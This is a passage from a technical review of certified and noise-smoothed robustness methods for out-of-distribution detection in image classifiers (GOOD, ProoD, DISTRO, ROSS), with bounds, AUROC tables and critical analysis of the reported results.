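These limits are exact for a single neuron but wider than necessary in later layers, because the method treats each neuron separately. If a second neuron computes the same output and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, yet the method puts it between −0.8 and 0.8. In an ordinary deep network, the intervals soon become too wide to be useful. But the formulas are differentiable, so one can train a network so that its intervals stay narrow.

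### GOOD: a proven limit on confidence

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein used interval bounds to train detectors in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Their method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), resembles ACET but lowers a proven upper bound on the confidence around each training outlier, rather than the highest confidence PGD finds there.

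The detection score is the maximum softmax probability. If $u_{kl}$ is the upper limit on the difference between logits $k$ and $l$ around the image $x$, then

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \max_k p_k(x') \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no logit exceeds another by more than 1, no class can have a probability above $1/(1+9e^{-1}) = 0.23$. For one CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, the guaranteed limit for a GOOD network was 22.7%.

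GOOD leaves in-distribution images unperturbed, so its certificates cover only the "Out" setting. The perturbation budget is 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 2.6/255, a third of the usual 8/255.

The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, so, as with ATOM, some of them showed CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence around a stray cat also lowers the network's confidence on CIFAR-10's own cats. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the certified loss only to the outliers in each batch with the lowest limits, and trained on the rest without considering perturbations. The share of outliers under the certified loss controls a trade-off, as these AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 show:

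| Share of outliers with certified loss | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0.000 |
| 40% | 0.896 | 0.382 | 0.248 |
| 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues considered 80% the best compromise. The 80% network classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as an ordinary network of similar design. Certifying labels on in-distribution images lowers accuracy far more. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that an earlier classifier trained with interval bounds at 2/255 reached only 71.2%.

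ACET scored 0.745 under the same attack, compared with GOOD's 0.482. But ACET has no certificate, so its true worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 0.745, while GOOD's is between 0.423 and 0.482.

A certified score is also easier to reproduce. When Meinke and colleagues retested the published GOOD network, their certified AUROC of 0.425 was almost the same as the original, but their attacked AUROC was 0.639 instead of 0.482. Their attack presumably missed perturbations that the original attack had found.

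### Certified for which outliers?

A certificate covers the perturbations of one image. Certifying 1,000 pictures of flowers proves nothing about another picture of a flower, let alone a different kind of outlier, such as a stroller. A certified AUROC is therefore a guarantee for the outliers in the test set and only a statistical estimate for similar ones.

The certified AUROC of GOOD's digit classifier varied widely between outlier sets. With MNIST as the closed set and a budget of 0.3, it was 0.994 for grey versions of CIFAR-10 images but 0.033 for handwritten letters. The clean AUROC for letters was 0.990, so testing on unperturbed images would not have revealed how weak the guarantee was. On the house-number classifier, the certified AUROC was at least 0.973 for all four outlier sets at a budget of 0.03. In experiments, GOOD's guarantees often extended to datasets that were absent from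 training, but the proof does not ensure that they will.

### ProoD: a certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Interval bounds restricted GOOD to fairly shallow networks, which are less accurate than a ResNet. Meinke and colleagues avoided this with ProoD, which they proposed in the same paper as their attacks on ATOM and ACET. An ordinary classifier gives each class a probability $q_y(x)$, and a small separate discriminator gives the probability $D(x)$ that the input is in-distribution. ProoD combines them as

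$$p_y(x) = D(x)\,q_y(x) + \frac{1-D(x)}{K}.$$

When the discriminator rejects an input, each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a flower so that the classifier gives "frog" a probability of 1, but a certificate limits the discriminator's output $D$ to 0.2. With ten classes, the final confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28. Only the discriminator needs a certificate, so the classifier can be any network.

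Training takes three steps:

1. Train a five-layer discriminator on CIFAR-10 images and on outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. For each outlier, use the interval limit on the discriminator's output within a budget of 0.01. Leave the CIFAR-10 images unperturbed.
2. Add a constant, 3 for CIFAR-10, to the discriminator's output before the sigmoid. The training loss gives outliers as much weight as ordinary images, which makes $D$ too low for a system that rarely meets outliers.
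3. Freeze the discriminator and train a ResNet18 with outlier exposure, applied to the combined probabilities $p_y$.

ProoD also fixes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved ReLU networks have far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights. As an input grows without limit, the non-negative features entering that layer nearly always grow too, so $D$ falls to 0 and the confidence falls to $1/K$.

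These are ProoD's AUROCs with attacks on outliers only, at a budget of 0.01:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 closed set: clean | Attacked | Certified | CIFAR-100 closed set: clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| SVHN | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| LSUN classrooms | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
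| Smooth noise | 0.999 | 0.388 | 0.382 | 0.989 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The certificate barely reduces ProoD's performance on clean images. ProoD classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its clean AUROCs were close to those of plain outlier exposure. Its attacked and certified scores differ by at most 0.014, so neither a stronger attack nor a tighter proof would change the results much.

The certified scores are low because the discriminator is a weak detector. On its own, it had a clean AUROC of 0.629 and a certified AUROC of 0.571 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Combining it with the classifier can't raise the certified score, because the proof must assume that the classifier gives an attacked outlier full confidence but gives a legitimate image only its actual confidence. Larger discriminators didn't help.

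ProoD's guarantee is very weak at a practical threshold, where the detector accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold it also accepts 48.0% of clean CIFAR-100 images. The attack raised that rate to 99.7%, and the certified upper bound is 99.9%. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tested gives a useful guarantee on this measure.

ATD scored 0.641 on the same pair of datasets with outliers perturbed by 8/255, and its scores hardly fell further under AutoAttack. The 0.641 is only an upper limit on ATD's true score, but ProoD's true score is at most 0.468 with a third of that perturbation budget. ATD is therefore probably the more robust of the two, though nobody has proved it.

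Meinke and colleagues also combined the discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier, which can withstand attacks on its predicted labels. This improved detection of attacked outliers, but the certificates still covered only outliers.

### Smoothing with noise and a diffusion model

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for interval bounds. It averages a classifier's output $F$ over many copies of an image with random noise added:

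$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[F(x+\delta)\right].$$

The average changes slowly. If an attacker moves the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of $r$, no class probability in $G$ can change by more than $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,r/\sigma$. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used this to limit an outlier's confidence. If the top class has a smoothed probability $p$ above 1/2, then for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$,

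$$\max_c G_c(x+\delta) \le p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the experiments $\sigma$ was 0.12. With $p = 0.6$, the confidence stays below 0.80 for perturbations smaller than 0.030. With $p = 0.7$ the limit is 1.12, which is useless for a probability. The formula is informative only when $p$ lies between 0.5 and about 0.66, and the permitted perturbation is then below 0.05. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, that is less than a quarter of one brightness step.

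The "guaranteed" $\ell_2$ AUROC that Franco and colleagues calculated from this limit is not a worst-case score. The budget differs from image to image, and an image with $p$ of 1/2 or less gets a score of 0, which for an outlier counts as a successful detection. They also applied the formula to in-distribution images as well as outliers. Because the formula rises with $p$, it leaves the ranking of certified images unchanged, so the result mostly measures how well the smoothed classifier separates unperturbed images. ATOM, for example, scored 0.972 on this measure with CIFAR-10 as the closed set, but 0.447 under an attack on outliers at 0.01. Using a fixed radius and raising only the outliers' scores would have given a real guarantee, because the limit on how fast $G$ changes holds for every $p$.

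The full method, DISTRO, puts a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier to apply diffusion-denoised smoothing. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes this technique in three steps: add noise to the input, remove it with a pre-trained diffusion model, and classify the result. Denoising is needed because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, and it can also remove some of the adversarial perturbation. DISTRO denoises only once, because repeated denoising would destroy information about the original image.

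DISTRO keeps ProoD's discriminator, which supplies a proper certificate for outliers at a budget of 0.01. These are AUROCs averaged over several outlier datasets:

| Closed set | Method | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 |
| CIFAR-10 | DISTRO | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 0.909 | 0.438 | 0.377 |
| CIFAR-100 | DISTRO | 0.909 | 0.628 | 0.375 |

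The diffusion model raises the score under attack but does not change the certified score. Franco and colleagues note that the randomness of diffusion makes standard attacks much less effective, so the improvement may partly reflect a weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO's true worst-case score could be between 0.595 and 0.832. When they retrained the methods on the same architecture and outliers, DISTRO's lead under attack shrank to 0.717 against 0.646.

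Their results for the retrained networks also contain an error. They report a certified AUROC of 0.976 and an attacked AUROC of 0.628 for ATOM at the same budget, but a certified score cannot exceed the attacked score.

DISTRO helps with in-distribution classification. It classified 73.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with 2.7% for ProoD, but its accuracy fell to 27.1% at 8/255.

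### ROSS: a median and a measure of instability

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use noise without retraining anything. Their method, ROSS, works on top of an existing classifier and an existing detection score, such as the maximum softmax probability. It needs no training outliers. For each input, it works like this:

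1. Make 25 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each.
2. Compute the base score of every copy, with high meaning in-distribution.
3. Take the median of these scores, $S_{\mathrm{med}}$. A few extreme copies hardly affect it.
4. Measure how far each score lies from the median, and take the median of those distances, $\sigma_{\mathrm{med}}$. A large value means that the score is unstable.

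Stoica and colleagues expected scores to be more stable around in-distribution images than around outliers. But some far outliers have scores that are consistently low, and a detector shouldn't reward those for being stable. ROSS therefore gives a bonus for stability only above a cut-off $S_{95}$, which 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed:

$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\mathrm{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\mathrm{med}} - S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\mathrm{med}}}\right),$$

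with $\lambda = 0.05$. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and two images both have a median of 0.8. If $\sigma_{\mathrm{med}}$ is 0.02 for a cat and 0.1 for a flower, the cat gets 0.6 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.3 and the flower 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9. An image with a median of 0.5 keeps that score however stable it is.

The attacks used 40 PGD steps and perturbed either the in-distribution images or the outliers, never both. The best base score was fDBD, which estimates how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. The table compares it alone, with ROSS, and with PRO, the 2025 method that perturbs each test image to lower its score. Each cell gives the average AUROC for "In" and then for "Out":

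| Closed set | Budget | fDBD alone | With PRO | With ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.762 / 0.695 | 0.827 / 0.749 | 0.810 / 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.589 / 0.435 | 0.724 / 0.476 | 0.743 / 0.746 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.355 / 0.179 | 0.541 / 0.196 | 0.591 / 0.588 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 0.547 / 0.512 | 0.589 / 0.508 | 0.645 / 0.654 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 0.329 / 0.304 | 0.388 / 0.284 | 0.571 / 0.585 |
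| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.110 / 0.110 | 0.152 / 0.093 | 0.426 / 0.447 |

ROSS resists attacks that lower in-distribution scores about as well as attacks that raise outliers' scores. PRO mostly helps against the first kind and does little against the second. At a perturbation size of 8/255, though, ROSS is only a little better than chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on CIFAR-100. At the usual threshold on CIFAR-10, it accepts 82% of attacked outliers.

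These scores may be too high, because PGD followed the gradient of the base score on a single image and ignored the noise. A perturbation tuned to exact pixel values can lose its effect when the detector adds noise with a standard deviation three times as large as the budget. An attacker can try to counter this by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Stoica and colleagues tried this with five copies at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and ROSS scored about 0.03 higher than under the simpler attack. Five copies give only a rough gradient, so the test doesn't rule out a better attack with more copies and steps. They also report that black-box attacks, which use no gradients, failed within 8/255, but they give no scores.

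### Does the instability measure help?

Most of the benefit on clean images seems to come from the median. With GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, these were the AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median only | 0.837 | 0.699 | 0.842 |
| Instability only | 0.705 | 0.344 | 0.384 |
| Median divided by instability | 0.390 | 0.710 | 0.716 |
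| ROSS | 0.847 | 0.698 | 0.842 |

On CIFAR-10, the median alone scored slightly higher than ROSS with fDBD (0.868 to 0.866) and clearly higher with the energy score (0.875 to 0.844). Stoica and colleagues don't report how the median alone performs under attack, so it isn't clear whether the instability measure makes the detector more robust. They didn't attack the ImageNet detector.

The bonus begins at $S_{95}$, so it can't move a score across that value. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, ROSS should therefore accept nearly the same outliers as the median alone. With GEN, the shares of outliers accepted are the same on CIFAR-100 (69.5%) and close on ImageNet (48.6% and 49.0%), but on CIFAR-10 the reported share falls from 53.8% to 45.8%. The formula can't explain this drop unless the cut-off in those runs was lower than its definition implies.

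The amount of noise mattered much more than the bonus. With GEN on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.912 on clean data but 0.189 when the attacker perturbed outliers by 8/255. Noise of 0.1 gave 0.847 and 0.543, and noise of 0.25 gave 0.588 and 0.505. The number of copies hardly mattered, as 5, 25 and 100 copies gave AUROCs within 0.02 of one another at every budget.

ROSS adds little running time on single images because the graphics card processes all 25 copies together. On an RTX 4060 Ti, computing the maximum softmax probability took 9.6 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, and ROSS took 11.4. The added time could be much greater on a card already processing large batches of images.

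Stoica and colleagues didn't compare ROSS with ATD, RODEO or AROS. They suggest that strong attacks may still require adversarially trained defences. Published results also suggest this, since ATD averaged 0.837 for "In" and 0.862 for "Out" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although its outlier datasets were different and mostly far from CIFAR-10.

ROSS doesn't certify anything either, although median smoothing can in principle support a certificate. If an attacker moves an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of $r$, the new median can't exceed the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantile of the original noisy scores, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, which is 17 times ROSS's noise level. $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ is then practically 1, so the certificate would exclude almost no scores. More noise would tighten the bound, but at a noise level of 0.25 the clean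 AUROC had already fallen to 0.588.
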